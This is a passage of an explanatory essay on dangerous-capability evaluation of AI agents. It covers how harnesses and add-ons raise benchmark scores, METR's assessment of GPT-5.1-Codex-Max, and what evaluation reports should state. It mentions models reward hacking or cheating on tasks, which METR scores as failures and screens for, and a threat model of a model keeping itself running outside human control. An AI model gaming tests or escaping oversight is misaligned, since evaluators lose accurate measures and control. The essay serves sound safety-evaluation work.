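The bound applies to a model's average score when only legitimate successes count. A lucky run, a leaked answer or a trick can produce a score above it. METR counts clear cases of reward hacking as failures. If it had counted them as successes, its estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon would have been 3 hours 50 minutes instead of 2 hours 42 minutes.

A model's benchmark score is a lower bound on the best possible benchmark result, because a better harness could raise the score on the same tasks. METR also treats its benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what agents can do in practice, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. It bases this judgement on experience with earlier agents, which could solve many hour-long programming tasks but still made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine. An add-on that made agents more reliable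 outside benchmarks would weaken that judgement.

### Add-ons that arrive after release

Evaluators test a model before or soon after its release, but other people keep writing add-ons for it for as long as they can run it. This was already a concern in 2023, before skills existed, when Davidson and colleagues studied ways to improve a finished model without repeating its main training. They expressed each gain as the equivalent increase in training compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Davidson's group found that some techniques were equivalent to a 10-fold to 100-fold increase. LATS, an early agent harness, was equivalent to about a 10-fold increase.

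Those figures describe the weaker models and simpler harnesses of 2023 and do not apply to current coding agents. In a later example that directly concerns coding, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), whose results Starace summarises, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot. An evaluator who tested only the simpler set-up would have missed nearly half of the tasks the model could already solve.

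Before running the GAIA experiment, Starace predicted that better models would need less help, which would make the problem shrink by itself. The results supported this only on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Differences in tools may have inflated these gaps, and all the models ran with their reasoning turned off. Even so, a strong model's stable score on easy tasks is poor evidence that a new harness couldn't help it with hard tasks, which include most dangerous ones.

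Add-ons can also spread between models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if a powerful harness works well with many models, a thief could use it to improve all of them. They suggest that developers may need to protect harnesses as carefully as model weights, unless a harness is so closely fitted to one model that neither is much use without the other.

### What evaluators do about it

When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it checked in several ways whether it was underestimating the model. It tried two alternatives to its usual harness, Codex and a simple loop that automatically summarises old history, and both seemed to do worse. It allowed up to 32 million tokens for each attempt and found little benefit beyond 5 million. Staff also read failed runs to see whether the model or the task caused the failure. Removing seven flawed tasks raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes,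 well within the original margin of error.

METR also asked OpenAI for information that no outside test could provide. OpenAI stated that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published report. The assurance is still useful because a developer may use add-ons internally that outsiders never see, but its reliability depends on the developer's honesty and knowledge.

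In its later comparison with Claude Code and Codex, METR used a program to search the runs for cheating and had a person review the suspicious ones. It also plotted how each agent's score rose with the number of tokens used. Claude Code's curve had not clearly levelled off, so METR tested it again with a larger token budget. Like this comparison, earlier trials with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 in Claude Code showed no major improvement. Several checks have therefore supported METR's choice of harness, though only on its kind of task. METR expects to repeat these comparisons periodically as new models appear.

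Frontier developers also have official rules to consider. In January 2026, METR published a reference for these developers' staff that summarises the main provisions of the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

### The objection that nobody can test every add-on

Evaluators can't test every published skill or combination of skills, let alone skills that don't exist yet. If a measured score is only a lower bound, a critic may conclude that such a score can never show a model is safe.

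Evaluators can simplify the problem by testing what add-ons supply instead of the add-ons themselves. No matter how many add-ons exist, each can offer only instructions, information, code or access. An evaluator can give the agent a generous version of all four: a procedure written by an expert in the dangerous task, the relevant documents, working tools, and the accounts that an attacker could plausibly obtain. If the agent still fails by a wide margin, a skill from a public registry is unlikely to make the difference. However, this approach depends on the expert, and evaluators would have to keep a good procedure for a dangerous task secret.

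Evaluators can use a safety margin to cover the remaining uncertainty. METR needed to know only whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's limit could be high enough for it to speed up AI research more than tenfold or keep itself running outside human control. It estimated how quickly the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, allowed for OpenAI having had a similar model internally before the release, and took a value near the top of the range of forecasts. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too short for either danger.

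METR designed this margin for future models, but it also covers many add-ons. A harness that tripled the model's time horizon would have raised it to about 8 hours, still well below the forecast. The margin would not have covered a tenfold improvement, and METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough could break the trend.

Such a margin is also temporary, and METR's forecast covered only six months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found from METR's later evaluations of public models that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A conclusion that depended on models staying below 20 hours may not hold for newer ones.

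A model that works through add-ons needs retesting on a fixed date, and it should also be retested when a new kind of add-on greatly improves results on ordinary tasks. A company that runs the model on its own servers can restrict it after a bad result, but nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded. A model with downloadable weights therefore needs a wider safety margin before release.

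No list of tests can establish the most a model could do with add-ons. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs only good reason to think that plausible improvements to the set-up would leave it short of the dangerous level. Tests with a few strong set-ups, plus a generous margin, can provide that reason if the model is far below that level. If it is close, the tests aren't enough, and the developer has to rely on safeguards instead of the model's inability.

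### What a report should state

A reader can judge a result for a model with add-ons only if the report gives the following:

- the purpose of the test: to compare models, to predict how a product performs, or to find the most a model could do
- the versions of the model, harness and add-ons, with the reasoning setting and the limits on time and tokens
- where the tasks came from, whether anyone chose them to suit the add-on, and what the agent could reach on the network
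- the number of runs in each condition and the result of an unchanged rerun
- the number of tasks solved in both conditions, only with the add-on, only without it, and in neither, with an interval for the difference
- how often the add-on loaded and how often the agent used it
- how the testers scored runs that reached a limit, broke down or cheated
- the cost of each attempt and each solved task, with token counts and prices
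- for a dangerous capability, the set-ups tried, the effort spent on each, the safety margin, and the date or event that will prompt a retest
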